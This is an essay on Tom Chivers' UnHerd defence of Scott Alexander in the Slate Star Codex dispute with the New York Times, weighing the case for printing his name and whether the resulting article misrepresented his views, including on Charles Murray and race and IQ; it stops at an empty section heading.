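# Tom Chivers' defence of Scott Alexander in the dispute between Slate Star Codex and the New York Times

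## What was the dispute, and what part did Tom Chivers play in it?

Slate Star Codex (SSC) was a blog about science, psychiatry, philosophy, politics and artificial intelligence (AI). A psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area wrote it from 2013 to 2020 under the name Scott Alexander. He deleted it in June 2020, after a reporter told him that the New York Times would print his real name in an article about the blog. The article came out in February 2021 as "Silicon Valley's Safe Space". People had first argued about whether the paper should name him, but by then they were also arguing about whether it had treated him fairly, and whether the rationalists, the community around SSC, deserved their reputation as a way into far-right politics.

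Tom Chivers, a British science writer, defended Alexander in two articles for UnHerd, a conservative British opinion site. The first appeared in the week of the deletion and the second three days after the Times article. Chivers also had a small part in the events, since he had given the Times reporter an interview and encouraged others to do the same.

### The blog and the rationalists

"Scott Alexander" is a partial pseudonym, made up of the blogger's real first and middle names. In *Statement on New York Times Article*, his reply to the newspaper, Alexander traced the habit of using these names to a blog he had started in college. Gideon Lewis-Kraus (2020), who covered the affair for the New Yorker, noted that the blog's title, "Slate Star Codex", is an imperfect anagram of the alias. Chivers had once worked out the surname from clues on the blog, which he admitted was "a mildly creepy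 thing to do". Alexander conceded that he had not always guarded his surname well, but he had kept it out of the newspapers.

Chivers described Alexander's posts as ranging from discussions of new antidepressants to philosophical essays on why people disagree, along with puns and short stories. Together they fill more than nine thousand pages. Many of the readers were rationalists, a community partly online and partly in the Bay Area, with Slate Star Codex and the group blog LessWrong as its two centres. Rationalists study the biases in human judgement, worry that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and try to work out which charities do the most good.

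SSC and its forum on Reddit had rules of debate. Under one, which Alexander's circle called the principle of charity, readers who thought a belief too stupid to hold were to consider that they might have misunderstood it. Commenters had to argue the facts politely, without shouting opponents down or calling them racists. As a result, feminists debated men's rights activists there, and opponents of abortion debated its supporters. This openness also made the site easy to attack because, as Chivers noted, anyone planning a hatchet job (an article written to damage its subject) could find something appalling in the comments. The rationalists knew this, and many were afraid when they heard that a Times reporter was asking about them.

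### From the reporter's first calls to the published article

The reporter was Cade Metz, who covered technology for the Times. He seems to have started his interviews at the beginning of June 2020. One of his sources was Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin and a friend of Alexander. Aaronson already knew Metz from Metz's reporting on quantum computing, and recalled spending a couple of hours on the phone with him in *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius*, a post from the week of the deletion. A commenter on that post said that Jacob Falkovich, a rationalist writer, had given Metz an interview on 1 June.

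Alexander talked to Metz in mid-June. His *Statement*, written eight months later, dates the start of the affair to "early 2020", but the post he wrote at the time is better evidence, and it puts the conversation in the week before the deletion. Chivers (2021) also says Metz got in touch in June.

In his farewell post, Alexander (2020) wrote that Metz had promised a mostly positive piece about SSC as a gathering place for people in technology, and as having been early to parts of the coronavirus story. In March 2020 Alexander had published a long review of the evidence on face masks, which concluded, against early official advice in the United States, that they probably helped. In *A grand anticlimax*, Aaronson (2021) wrote that Metz had told him in June that the rationalists' early warnings about Covid were part of what drew him to the subject. Alexander later said that he did not know whether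 the pitch had been true. There is little doubt that Metz made it, since he gave much the same account to two people, but it is weaker evidence of what his editors wanted.

Metz then told Alexander that he had discovered his surname and would print it. Metz separately told Chivers by email that his editors would not let him do the piece without the real name. Alexander objected, citing his patients and his own safety, but the paper did not give way. The Times publicly declined to discuss what it might publish. An unnamed source told The Verge, a technology site, that nobody had started writing the story when the blog disappeared.

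Alexander deleted the blog on the evening of Monday 22 June. The Washington Free Beacon and Rothschild (2020), in *Doxxing Scott Alexander is Profoundly Illiberal*, both give the Monday. Other accounts give 23 June, including that of Chivers, who wrote that SSC was gone on Tuesday morning. The time difference probably explains this, because a Monday evening in California is already Tuesday in London. Alexander replaced the blog's several million words with a single post, whose title began "NYT Is Threatening My Safety". In it he accused the paper of planning to "doxx" him, or publish his identity against his wishes. Not all of his supporters thought this was the right word for a newspaper naming the subject of an article.

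The post did what Alexander hoped, at least for a while. By his count, 513,000 people read it and hundreds, perhaps thousands, cancelled their subscriptions to the Times. At his request, supporters drew up a petition asking only that the paper leave his real name out of the planned piece. More than 6,000 people signed it within a few days, including the psychologists Steven Pinker and Jonathan Haidt and the philosopher Peter Singer. By February Aaronson, who had also signed, put the number at 8,000.

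No article appeared that summer. In July Alexander put the old posts back online with comments closed, and over the following months he rearranged his life so that he could survive being named. He resigned from the clinic where he worked. In the opening post of his next blog, he explained that he had wanted to stay but left to spare his employer the fallout. He had also lost a five-figure sum in advertising and readers' donations. He then founded his own practice, Lorien Psychiatry, which offers low-cost treatment. On 21 January 2021 he launched SSC's successor, Astral Codex Ten, on the newsletter platform Substack, where he made his surname public.

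Alexander's real name had been public for three weeks when the Times article appeared on Saturday 13 February. Quillette's *Scott Alexander, Philosopher King of the Weird People* (2021) points out that the paper printed the name only after Alexander had done so himself, and after he had a lucrative deal with Substack. This complicates any claim that the Times unmasked him, but it does not show that he had stopped minding. Alexander wrote that he had gone back to blogging under his real name to end the constant threat that somebody would reveal it, and the threat he had in mind was chiefly this article. He thought the article was very negative and had published his reply by the next day.

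### Chivers' book and the $1,000 bet

Chivers had already written a book about the people involved when the dispute began. He spent seven years at the Telegraph and three at BuzzFeed before going freelance, according to *Tom Chivers*, his professional website, and won the Royal Statistical Society's prize for statistical journalism in 2018 and 2020. His first book, *The AI Does Not Hate You*, came out in 2019 and was later retitled *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*. The original title comes from an aphorism by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading rationalist, about how a superhuman machine could wipe people out without malice because it had another use for their atoms.

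In the book Chivers tries to decide how seriously to take this. He met many of the best-known rationalists, although Yudkowsky would answer only technical questions, over Skype. Aaronson, in *Book Review*, called it the first book-length examination of the community. He valued it because Chivers, as an outsider, had asked whether the rationalists' ideas were true, while most writers asked only whether they were odd or offensive. He also predicted that critics would mainly complain that Chivers understood the rationalists so well, and agreed with them so often, that he must be a closet rationalist who could not claim a journalist's detachment. Aaronson answered that Chivers kept putting objections to the people he met, some of which would be fatal to their worldview if they held up. Aaronson is not neutral, since he appears in a sympathetic passage of the book about a row over one of his own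 blog comments, and Chivers thanked him underneath the review. But he and the critics he imagined would agree that the book is friendly to the rationalists.

In his June 2020 article, Chivers described a bet about his book. About two years earlier, when rationalists knew that a journalist was writing about them, one of them predicted that whatever he published would be "hugely negative" towards the community, and offered to bet on it. Scott Alexander took the other side, though Chivers didn't name him until the end of the article. The stake was $1,000, to go to a charity of the winner's choice. The book was not a hatchet job, so Alexander won.

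Chivers meant the anecdote to show how suspicious the rationalists were and why, in his view, they had reason to be. He remarked that it would have been "incredibly easy" to write the hostile book. Alexander had been willing to bet his own money on a journalist's good faith when others in his circle were not, which makes it harder to explain his reaction to the Times as a reflex dislike of the press. The bet was a poor guide to what Metz would write, because it concerned only one author, who turned out to like his subjects.

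### An admirer, a source and an advocate

The June article is titled "Slate Star Codex must remain anonymous". *Tom Chivers*, UnHerd's running list of his work, dates it to 24 June 2020, and Aaronson updated his own post that day to link to it. Chivers' column had come out every Tuesday that month, including the day before, so this was an extra piece, written within about a day of the blog's disappearance.

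His other article on the affair followed on 16 February 2021. In between, he wrote for UnHerd nearly every week, mostly about the pandemic. No other title up to 9 February refers to SSC or the Times, but some of those columns may still mention the subject. One from December 2020 is titled "The nerds who saw the dangers of Covid", and Chivers cited SSC so often that he reckoned about a fifth of the links in all his UnHerd articles would be broken with the blog down.

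In June Chivers declared an interest, calling himself "a huge fan" of an "astonishing body of work". He also disclosed that he had spoken to Metz on the record and had encouraged others to do so if they felt comfortable, because he thought the article should include some voices in the blog's favour. In February he added that he had reassured Alexander and the rationalists, as far as he could, that Metz was working in good faith and was not preparing a hit job.

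Aaronson had done much the same on a larger scale. He suggested people for Metz to interview and urged them to agree. Some refused, and a few were livid that he had given Metz their email addresses without asking. So two of Alexander's warmest public defenders had also privately vouched for Metz, and both had some reason to feel responsible for the outcome.

Chivers was plainly partial on the merits of SSC, and he had a book about its community on sale. As a witness to the Times's conduct, his closeness is more of an advantage. He had the editors' condition in writing from Metz, which supports Alexander's account of it from a separate conversation. In June he also said that Metz had been "totally reasonable", had read the blog and been impressed by it, and was going to write a broadly positive piece, none of which helped the case against the paper. He held to this even after the email about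 the name, for which he blamed the editors. He had publicly predicted a positive piece before the article existed, and he thought the one that came out was close to misrepresentation.

His February summary of events is less reliable. Chivers wrote that Alexander "has since quit as a psychiatrist". Alexander had only left his job at a clinic and started Lorien Psychiatry, as Aaronson had reported three days earlier, and in his reply to the Times he was still apologising to his patients for the confusion. The error exaggerates how much the dispute harmed him, though it did harm him. Chivers also still introduced Alexander as "pseudonymous" and mentioned a new website without saying that Alexander had used it to publish his own name. This omission probably matters more, because anyone who relied on the February article alone would conclude that the Times had revealed the name.

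## Should the New York Times have printed Scott Alexander's real name?

In June 2020 Chivers argued that the Times should publish its piece about Slate Star Codex but leave out the blogger's surname, because printing it would hurt Alexander and help nobody else. He didn't claim that naming Alexander would be illegal, and he could only guess at the paper's rules.

### Chivers' argument

In his UnHerd article, Chivers first considered what the public would gain from learning Alexander's name. If the Times called Alexander a racist who ought to lose his job, Chivers would disagree, but he could follow the reasoning for printing the name. He expected an admiring piece, however, in which the name would only help people who wanted to destroy Alexander's career find him. He called printing it in such a piece "just crazy to me".

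This argument depends on the article being friendly. The one that came out eight months later was critical, so by Chivers' reasoning the paper then had at least an understandable motive for naming Alexander, although he had by that time published his name himself. The argument also oddly implies that a newspaper can improve its case for naming a man by being harsher about him. A better test for any article is how much the surname adds to readers' understanding. In a piece about a blog's ideas and its following in the technology industry, it probably adds very little.

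Chivers next argued that the harm was foreseeable, because some of it had already happened. He quoted Alexander's account of people who had opened Twitter accounts to spread his identity, urged his friends to drop him, and offered a reward for information that would discredit him. One had called his clinic, posing as a patient, to get him fired. According to Chivers, Alexander eventually had a mild nervous breakdown. Chivers mentioned only in parentheses that psychiatrists try to keep their private lives from their patients, although this turned out to be the stronger of the two arguments.

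Chivers distrusts many claims that the internet makes people unsafe, and he allowed that the danger to Alexander might be overstated too. He had worked out Alexander's surname himself. He had also just heard that somebody had "swatted" an SSC commenter, which means making a false report to send armed police to a person's home, but he said it was unclear whether this was true or had anything to do with the blog.

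The harassment is weaker evidence than it looks, because whoever called the clinic must already have known who Alexander was, as Matthew Keys observed in The Desk's *Popular science blog closes after New York Times journalist threatens to blow anonymity* (2020). Alexander plainly had enemies, but the most determined of them did not need the Times to identify him. Chivers wrote that even the online groups who hated Alexander most had refrained from naming him in public. That is hard to reconcile with a passage he had quoted a few paragraphs earlier, in which Alexander described the Twitter accounts. Publication would have mattered more for people who weren't looking for the name, such as future employers and patients.

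Alexander later conceded more than Chivers had. In *Still Alive* (2021), the first post on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that his anonymity let him feel safe but "probably wasn't literally necessary to keep me alive". Advisers had urged him to publish the death threats and explain what losing his job would do to his patients. He refused, partly because he did not think his arguments on these points were particularly strong.

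Alexander had better reason to fear for his career. In the early 2010s he blogged under his real name, and an interviewer for a psychiatry post found the blog and questioned whether having one was professional. By his account, it contained nothing controversial. He failed to get a training place that year, so he deleted the blog, started again under a pseudonym, and was hired on his next attempt.

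Aaronson, a friend of Alexander's, recommended Chivers' article on his blog as an "excellent piece". A commenter there quoted it only as evidence that Metz was not the one deciding whether to print the name. Aaronson was less sure than Chivers that the pseudonym was worth keeping. He had thought since 2015 that it could not last, because Alexander wrote too well to escape notice, and he hoped that Alexander would one day write under his full name. He still thought that the Times should wait until Alexander was ready.

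### Law and policy

A contributor to the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, explained in Reason's *Robby Soave on the New York Times / Slate Star Codex Controversy* that the plan to name Alexander was not tortious or otherwise unlawful, and that no general law forbids doxxing. The contributor was glad there is no such law, since "doxxing" has no clear definition outside narrow cases such as publishing somebody's bank account number, but still thought it worth asking when it is right to name a pseudonymous author.

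It is harder to say whether the Times's policy required it to print the name. Chivers suspected that it did and quoted a friend in technology journalism who said that the Times treats its internal rules as having "the status of constitutional law". The paper's written rules on anonymity are strict. Poynter (2016) reported that Dean Baquet, then the executive editor, had required a top editor to approve every use of an anonymous source. The guideline in Ethics and Journalism's *Best Practices* lets reporters use such sources only for newsworthy and credible information that the paper cannot report any other way.

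But these rules are about sources, and Alexander was the subject of the article. Jasper Jackson pointed out in the New Statesman (*Why is the New York Times threatening to reveal blogger Scott Alexander's true identity?*, 2020) that they are aimed mainly at people who comment anonymously on something other than themselves. This makes the rules a poor excuse for printing the name, but it also weakens Chivers' appeal to consistency, because his precedent was that the Times leaves sources unnamed when it fears for their safety. A newspaper gets information for its readers in return for protecting a source, and usually gets nothing comparable for protecting the person it is writing about.

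Chivers wrote that the Times had recently allowed people anonymity in similar situations, but he gave no examples. Hoonhout (2020) gave one in *What an NYT reporter's doxing threat says about the paper's 'standards'*, written for the conservative National Review. Earlier that year, the Times had profiled the socialist podcast Chapo Trap House and called one of its hosts "Virgil Texas", explaining that he lived and worked under that pseudonym. Since there was no fixed rule, Hoonhout doubted that Metz had been unable to protect Alexander.

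Virgil Texas is a good counterexample to any absolute rule, but his situation was not quite the same. By the paper's account, he went by one name throughout his life. Alexander used his pseudonym with readers and his legal surname with patients, so an editor could argue that his pseudonym concealed something that the podcaster's did not. But it concealed a medical practice that he had professional reasons to keep separate, while the explanation Hoonhout quoted for Virgil Texas contains no mention of danger or professional duty. If convenience was enough to justify using the podcaster's pseudonym, Alexander's reasons seem sufficient too.

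Other comparisons were weaker. Aaronson cited the street artist Banksy, but one of his commenters pointed out that the Times had reported in 2016 on researchers who thought they had identified Banksy. The same commenter suggested a closer match, a 2015 Times article about a pseudonymous "cranky blogger" who campaigned to preserve the ordinary in New York.

In a 2017 essay that The Desk quoted during the dispute, the paper's standards editor, Philip Corbett, wrote that "no set of guidelines can cover every situation". He listed people worried about their safety among the subjects who presented editors with tough decisions, and said editors had to balance fairness and privacy against their main aim of telling readers what they knew. If Corbett described the paper's practice correctly, its editors could choose whether to print Alexander's name.

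Times employees disagreed over the decision, according to The Daily Beast's *The Latest Squabble Inside The New York Times*. Four of the paper's journalists wrote to Alexander offering to explain its standards, and he got four incompatible explanations, among them that Metz was following the rules and that Metz was flagrantly breaking them. Alexander guessed that some guideline of this kind existed, that some departments followed it more slavishly than others, and that he had been unlucky in which department covered him. This is also the most plausible reading of the other evidence. Metz could have been telling the truth when he said that his editors insisted on the name, even if no policy forced them to.

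### The newspaper's case

The Times' only argument in its defence in 2020 came from a spokeswoman, Eileen Murphy, who said the paper aimed to give readers "all the accurate and relevant information we can" when reporting on newsworthy or influential figures. Nobody disputed that the surname was accurate, but Chivers questioned whether it was relevant, and Murphy's statement did not address that.

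Jackson thought the Times might have a better answer that it had not disclosed, perhaps that Alexander's identity was integral to the story and the story was important enough to justify harming him. Jackson wrote that Alexander's defenders had dismissed this possibility on little more than his word because they knew him or his work, which was "not a luxury the rest of us have". On the information available, Jackson found it hard to see why the Times needed the name, but wanted more than Alexander's account before condemning the paper.

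This was a fair warning, though it applies to some of Chivers' claims more than others. Chivers heard about the editors' condition from Metz himself, but for the harassment he relied on Alexander, who had a strong reason to stress it and turned out to think his own evidence of danger was weak.

Jackson also considered a British precedent. In 2009 the Times of London exposed a police officer who wrote an award-winning blog as "NightJack", and it later emerged that the paper had identified him by hacking. Alexander has cited the same case, adding that the officer's chief made him delete the blog to keep his job. Jackson saw important differences between the cases, since Alexander was not a whistleblower and could have written most of his posts without being a psychiatrist. No one suggested that Metz had broken the law to find him, either.

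Metz gave a much fuller defence in March 2024, when the rationalist blogger ZMD asked him what public interest there had been in revealing the surname (*My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*). Metz replied that if Alexander had been "some random guy in the street", there would have been no article and no problem, but Alexander was influential and therefore worth writing about. As a later sign of this influence, he mentioned that SSC comes up in OpenAI's response to a lawsuit by Elon Musk. He said that when a newspaper writes about someone, it withholds facts only for a really good reason, such as the person being in a war zone or in real danger, and that the Times had discussed this countless times. Alexander had told him that being named would violate the ethics of psychiatry, but Metz considered that "his issue, not mine", since Alexander had chosen to become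 a very popular blogger. Metz also said that he had found the name in less than five minutes, and that a newspaper that leaves out obvious facts "ceases to serve its purpose".

Metz relied on a presumption that articles should include true facts about newsworthy people. He did not say that the story would have made less sense without the surname, so his account doesn't support Jackson's hypothesis. Alexander's influence explains why the Times wanted an article about him, but not what the surname would have added. Metz also said that this influence became "super clear" after the blog's deletion, and by then he had already told Alexander that the paper would use the name.

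Alexander had answered the argument that influence justifies naming someone three years earlier, after other journalists put it to him. They pointed out that serious reporting largely consists of disclosing what people would rather hide, and that journalists have a tradition of guessing at the identity of figures such as Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin. Alexander replied that most people do not set out to be influential. They start a blog, a few people read it and then many do, and if popularity removes their protection, no graduate student who mocks bad science on Twitter is safe. He would leave even Nakamoto alone, as long as he was harming nobody. Few editors could accept a rule that broad, but Chivers did not need it, because he asked only that the benefit to readers outweigh the harm.

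The underlying disagreement is about who has the burden of proof. Metz thinks the subject has to show why a fact should be left out, while Alexander thought that he started with a right to anonymity and that the newspaper had to make "an affirmative case" for removing it. Alexander probably loses by Metz's standard, since he admitted that he could not prove serious danger. But neither Murphy nor Metz identified anything that readers would have learned from the name, so the Times loses by Alexander's. Chivers' test falls between these positions, because it treats even a moderate harm as enough reason to withhold a name when there is almost no reason to print it.

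Metz's point about the five minutes is stronger than Alexander's friends liked to admit. Jackson found the name in about half an hour and thought many people would need no more than five minutes. One reader of ZMD's interview said a newspaper would look foolish if it made a mystery of somebody anyone could identify with two searches. But this also means that leaving the name out would have done readers less harm, since any who cared could have found it just as quickly.

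The Times also does not always print names that are easy to find. In July 2025 it gave anonymity to a blogger known as Crémieux, who had passed it hacked documents about the New York mayoral candidate Zohran Mamdani. The Guardian had already published the blogger's real name in March. Jane Kirtley, who teaches media ethics at the University of Minnesota, said in CJR's *Times Mamdani Article Using Hacked Documents from White Supremacist Draws Outcry* (2025) that she saw no need to promise anonymity. Patrick Healy, the paper's head of standards, answered that the truth of the information mattered most. The paper may have had an obligation to Crémieux that it did not have to Alexander, because only Crémieux was a source. Still, the case makes it hard to argue that a newspaper fails its readers whenever it omits a name they could look up.

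### Patients and readers

A patient trying to find the blog also faces a different task from a reader trying to find the author's real name. An SSC reader knows that the author is a Bay Area psychiatrist called Scott Alexander, and can search for the rest. A patient knows only the doctor's first name and surname, and may not know that the blog exists. A commenter on ZMD's interview made this objection to Metz, whose figure of five minutes applied only to the reader's search. A Times article that printed his full name alongside the name of the blog would have made the patient's search much easier.

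It is unclear how well hidden the blog was in June 2020. One of Aaronson's commenters reported that a search for the real name led straight to it, but another tried it and said it did not. Alexander says he had left older material online under his full name so that casual searchers would find that instead of SSC. He admitted his security was otherwise terrible, but it was meant to keep patients and employers from finding the blog, and it may have done that tolerably well.

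The reason for keeping patients away is that therapists are supposed to be "blank slates", onto whom a patient can project a distant father or an abusive partner. Alexander recalled a professor who kept a photograph of his children in his office. When a patient asked about it, the professor took it home that night and never displayed anything personal there again. Alexander considered him an extreme case, but said all psychiatrists think about the problem.

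Some doubted that this served patients. Aaronson wondered whether the world already had enough psychiatrists who were blank slates, and whether some patients might seek out a doctor because they liked his writing. Another commenter on the interview argued that patients can have a legitimate interest in their psychiatrist's public life, and gave the hypothetical example of one who spent half the week as a white supremacist politician. That example shows that psychiatrists cannot have an absolute right to remain blank slates, but it has little bearing on an article that, as far as Chivers and Alexander knew in June, was going to praise its subject.

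The essayist Tanner Greer set out the professional objection more fully in *The Framers and the Framed* (2021). Counsellors call it a "dual relationship" when a client also knows the therapist in some other capacity, and their profession treats this as an ethical breach. Greer extended the idea to the one-sided attachments that readers form to popular writers, though he acknowledged that the professional codes do not mention such attachments. He argued that fans or enemies of the blog might come to Alexander's office for treatment, and that Alexander could not have a healthy working relationship with them. Greer was himself involved in the dispute, since the organisers of the petition to the Times thanked him in *DontDoxScottAlexander.com*.

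Greer concluded that one person cannot be both a psychiatrist and the leader of an online community. What Alexander did next suggests that this is too strong. He doubted that he could do psychotherapy well as a public figure, but he went on practising psychiatry at Lorien. He announced that he was not accepting readers of the blog as patients, which is a sensible precaution against the dual relationships Greer described.

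Greer, like Aaronson, did not believe that Alexander could have kept his two identities apart for ever, but he thought that the choice between them, and its timing, should have been Alexander's. The months after June 2020 support this view, because Alexander used them to rearrange his working life and to take advice on his security from people more famous than he was. If the Times had named him that summer, he would have had to do this afterwards, with patients already in his care. The paper has never explained what its readers would have gained from learning his name.

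## Did the published article misrepresent him?

In UnHerd in June 2020, Chivers predicted a positive piece about SSC but also explained how a hostile journalist could put together a damaging one. He relied on the "1% rule", an old saying that a hyperactive 1% of any online community writes most of its comments. When he worked at Telegraph Blogs, the site had tens of thousands of readers, but the same hundred or so people kept commenting, usually to complain about immigration. He warned that a few such comments from SSC could make the whole community look racist or sexist.

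The piece was not positive, but it differed from the attack Chivers had described. The passages that Alexander and Aaronson objected to drew mainly on Alexander's own posts and acquaintances, and very little on his commenters. Another of Chivers' warnings was closer to what the newspaper published. Alexander had once written a long explanation of the neoreactionaries, a small far-right current that wants to replace democracy with monarchy, and then a long rebuttal of them. Some people read the explanation and decided that he was a neoreactionary.

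In February 2021 Chivers did not want to discuss whether the article was a hit job, since others had already argued about that. The libertarian magazine Reason, for example, called it a hit piece in its headline and said it had misinformed readers (*What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says*). Chivers wrote that Metz had come "perilously close to outright misrepresentation". He gave one example, which people have argued about ever since.

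### The sentence about Charles Murray

Charles Murray is an American political scientist best known for co-writing *The Bell Curve* (1994), a book about intelligence and class. Metz wrote that in one post Alexander had "aligned himself with Charles Murray", who, Metz said, had "proposed a link between race and IQ" in that book. He added that in another post Alexander had noted Murray's belief that Black people "are genetically less intelligent than white people".

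The first of these posts, "Three Great Articles On Poverty, and Why I Disagree With All Of Them" (May 2016), sorts opinions about poverty into four quadrants. Alexander put himself in the "southeast", among people who think that everyone is in this together but that helping the poor is really hard. Murray was the only public figure he could think of who belonged there with him. Both doubted that a 55-year-old Kentucky trucker could learn to code, and favoured a basic income, a guaranteed payment that would keep people out of poverty. Alexander wrote that neither of them "would dare reduce all class differences to heredity".

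Alexander reprinted this paragraph in his reply to the Times but left out the end. A reader of the blog Assistant Village Idiot (2016) had copied out the rest at the time. In it, Alexander admits that he supports a basic income only because he has no better ideas. In a follow-up the next month, *Three More Articles On Poverty, And Why They Disagree With Each Other* (2016), he was slightly more hopeful about relieving the worst poverty, but still thought that giving people money was the right approach.

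Alexander, Chivers and Aaronson all maintained that this agreement with Murray had nothing to do with race, but they described it differently. Alexander presented it as a view about welfare, that poor people need a stable income and that telling them to learn to code is neither compassionate nor sufficient. Aaronson (2021) wrote that Alexander and Murray agreed on basic income and "hereditarian leftism", roughly the view that genes affect how well people do in life and that society should help those who do badly. He called both positions progressive. Chivers wrote that the two men agreed there is a genetic component to poverty, "which surely there must be", and that the post did not mention race at all.

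Chivers and Aaronson read the paragraph more accurately than Alexander, who wrote it. He declined to put *all* class differences down to heredity, which allows that some of them are hereditary, and in a footnote he looked forward to genetic engineering as an eventual remedy. By leaving heredity out of his summary, he made the post sound blander than it was. One commenter under ZMD's interview with Metz thought the Times could have just quoted the paragraph, and that many of its readers would still have thought badly of Alexander.

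But whether genes help to explain poverty is a different question from whether races differ in intelligence, and Metz mentioned only Murray's views on race and intelligence. Anyone who had not read the post would assume that Alexander had sided with Murray about race. If Metz had described Murray as a supporter of basic income, the sentence would have been just as true but would have left a very different impression. Metz should have said what the two men agreed about, even though he had good reason to mention *The Bell Curve*, for which Murray is far better known.

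When ZMD put this objection to him in 2024, Metz accepted that a writer can cite someone on one subject without sharing his other views, but insisted that "what I wrote was true". He said that Alexander and his community often discussed these areas, and that there was a "dancing around" them both in print and in private. He added that he had done a great deal of reporting that did not appear in the story. Metz was defending the impression his sentence gave, but not the evidence he had offered for it. If his reporting had established what Alexander thought about race and IQ, he could have told readers what he had found, instead of citing a post about poverty that gave them no way to judge whether that impression was accurate.

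One of ZMD's commenters defended the sentence better than Metz did. The commenter argued that part of the article's point was that Alexander made room for disreputable ideas without risking his own credibility, and that agreeing with Murray on a safe subject was an example. This reading is ingenious, but readers could reach it only if they knew the subject was safe, which Metz did not tell them.

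### Alexander's views on race and IQ

Some of Metz's defenders say the sentence was fair because what it implied was true. Their main evidence is a private email to Topher Brennan dated 20 February 2014. Brennan published it in February 2021 because he thought Alexander was being dishonest about the neoreactionaries. Alexander has apparently never denied writing the email, and even his defenders tend to argue about what it means, not whether he wrote it. *The Scott Alexander Email*, by the pseudonymous critic segyges, reproduces the text with a hostile commentary.

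Alexander wrote the email to persuade Brennan that he was not wrong to "waste time with neoreactionaries". He began by saying that "HBD is probably partially correct or at least very non-provably not-correct". HBD, or "human biodiversity", is a label for claims that human populations differ genetically in traits such as intelligence. In support, he linked to a long post about the gap in test scores between Black and white Americans, and to a survey of specialists in mental testing that included questions about the same gap. He asked Brennan never to tell anyone, and threatened, perhaps jokingly, to leave the internet or take "some sort of horrible revenge" if he did.

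segyges concluded that Alexander could only have meant that Black Americans are probably less intelligent for genetic reasons. The links do make it hard to believe that he was thinking of anything other than race and IQ. But he hedged the statement twice, and one of his defenders under ZMD's interview argued that he was merely deferring to expert opinion. The commentary is also less trustworthy than the email itself. From a passing remark about the decline of modern poetry, segyges suggested that Alexander might be blaming the admission of Black students to universities.

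Even on a cautious reading, the email damages Alexander's reply to the Times. He had called the suggestion that he shared Murray's views on race a "weirdly brazen type of falsehood", but seven years earlier he had privately thought that such views were probably partly right, and had wanted to keep this secret. The email gives much less support to Metz's sentence. Metz did not mention it when ZMD challenged him, and an opinion Alexander expressed privately in 2014 does not make a 2016 post about poverty a post about race. The email also doesn't establish what Alexander believed by 2021.

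Alexander has since discussed the subject openly. In a January 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote about Richard Lynn's estimates of every country's average IQ, which ranged from 60 for Malawi to 108 for Singapore. Alexander acknowledged Lynn's racist opinions and "somewhat opportunistic methodology", but argued that the low African figures ought to please people who think the environment explains group differences. White Americans average 100 on IQ tests and Black Americans 85. Alexander reasoned that if genes accounted for the whole gap, Africans should also score about 85. If poor food, health care and schooling lower scores, Malawians should score considerably lower, since some of their children still starve and only 40% of students finish the eighth grade. A figure of 60 would therefore count against a purely genetic explanation. He added that it would not rule out a genetic component,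 and that Murray puts this at 50%.

The argument works only if Lynn's figures are roughly right. Alexander's follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On Lynn And IQ*, lists bad data and culturally biased tests among the reasons Malawians might be cleverer than their scores suggest. He did not adopt Murray's estimate or offer one of his own. The post is good evidence that he considers a genetic contribution to racial gaps a legitimate open question, and it somewhat supports Metz's claim that the subject recurs. But Metz could not have relied on it, because it appeared four years after his article.

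Chivers was therefore right about the sentence, although the suspicion behind it had more basis than he or Alexander acknowledged. Metz could have accurately reported that Alexander agreed with Murray about basic income and the limits of retraining, then separately set out whatever he knew about Alexander's views on race.

### What else Aaronson and Alexander objected to

Aaronson published fourteen complaints on the day the article appeared. He thought the piece "constantly insinuates nefarious beliefs and motives" through its word choice and omitted facts, and that the same methods could make anything sound shady. He did not accuse Metz of making false statements.

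Some of Aaronson's complaints are matters of taste, such as his dislike of the phrase "astoundingly verbose" and of the quotation marks around "Bayesian reasoning", the rationalists' term for adjusting beliefs as evidence comes in. At least one is doubtful. Metz mentioned that SSC's list of recommended blogs once included the philosopher Nick Land, and Aaronson replied that this was before Land became a neoreactionary. But Land published his best-known neoreactionary essay, "The Dark Enlightenment", in 2012, the year before SSC began. Aaronson had a better point when he observed that Metz wrote thousands of words about a writer without quoting even a few uninterrupted sentences of his prose.

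Metz also wrote that Alexander had described some feminists as "something close to Voldemort", the villain of the Harry Potter books. Alexander says he wrote this in 2014 about a specific group whom he accused of bullying people until they were suicidal. By 2017 he had crossed the sentence out and asked people to stop quoting it out of context. "Some feminists" is a fair enough description of a specific group, but Metz should have mentioned that Alexander had crossed the sentence out years before.

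Aaronson also objected to the treatment of AI safety. Metz had written that Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two founders of DeepMind, feared that AI might turn against humanity and so felt they were "among the only ones who were prepared to build it" safely. Aaronson thought this made a reasonable concern sound sinister, and preferred to describe them as voices for caution amid a mad rush to invest. His version is kinder but less exact, because Legg and Hassabis were building the technology themselves. He was more persuasive about Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Metz called a "polemicist and self-described AI researcher", a description that would have led readers who did not know his standing in the field to take him for a crank. Aaronson conceded that Yudkowsky lacks conventional credentials, but pointed out that recognised experts such as Stuart Russell credit him with a central part in the AI safety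 movement.

Covid was the most surprising omission, given Metz's original pitch. Aaronson named three rationalist writers, Zvi Mowshowitz, Jacob Falkovich and Kelsey Piper, who had been right about the risk in early 2020, and he credited many rationalists with being right later about masks, airborne transmission and new variants. He thought readers who knew this might have taken the group's stranger worries about the future more seriously.

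This success is easy to exaggerate, however. Chivers wrote that the community had been "remarkably good" at predicting the course of the pandemic, but neither he nor Aaronson tried to count how many rationalists had been right or wrong. Alexander was more modest about himself. According to Lewis-Kraus, he reviewed his own forecast after a month and gave it a "solid B-". He claimed to have done better than most of the news media, which he thought had weighed the risks badly. In his view, even a 10% chance of a ruinous pandemic should have been the headline. That is a narrower achievement than foreseeing Covid, but it was still relevant to an article about whether the rationalists' way of thinking was any good.

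Metz's account of one of his sources is also disputed. He wrote that Piper, a journalist herself, felt that "discussing both critics and supporters could be unfair". Piper told ZMD that she had actually criticised the habit of quoting one person on each side without finding out who is right, and had suggested data Metz could use to check whether SSC led readers to the far right. Metz answered that he had gone over everything with her before publication and that she complained only afterwards. If so, she had a chance to correct him. But by her account she had asked for more evidence, and readers of his sentence would think she wanted less criticism.

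### Why the article was so critical

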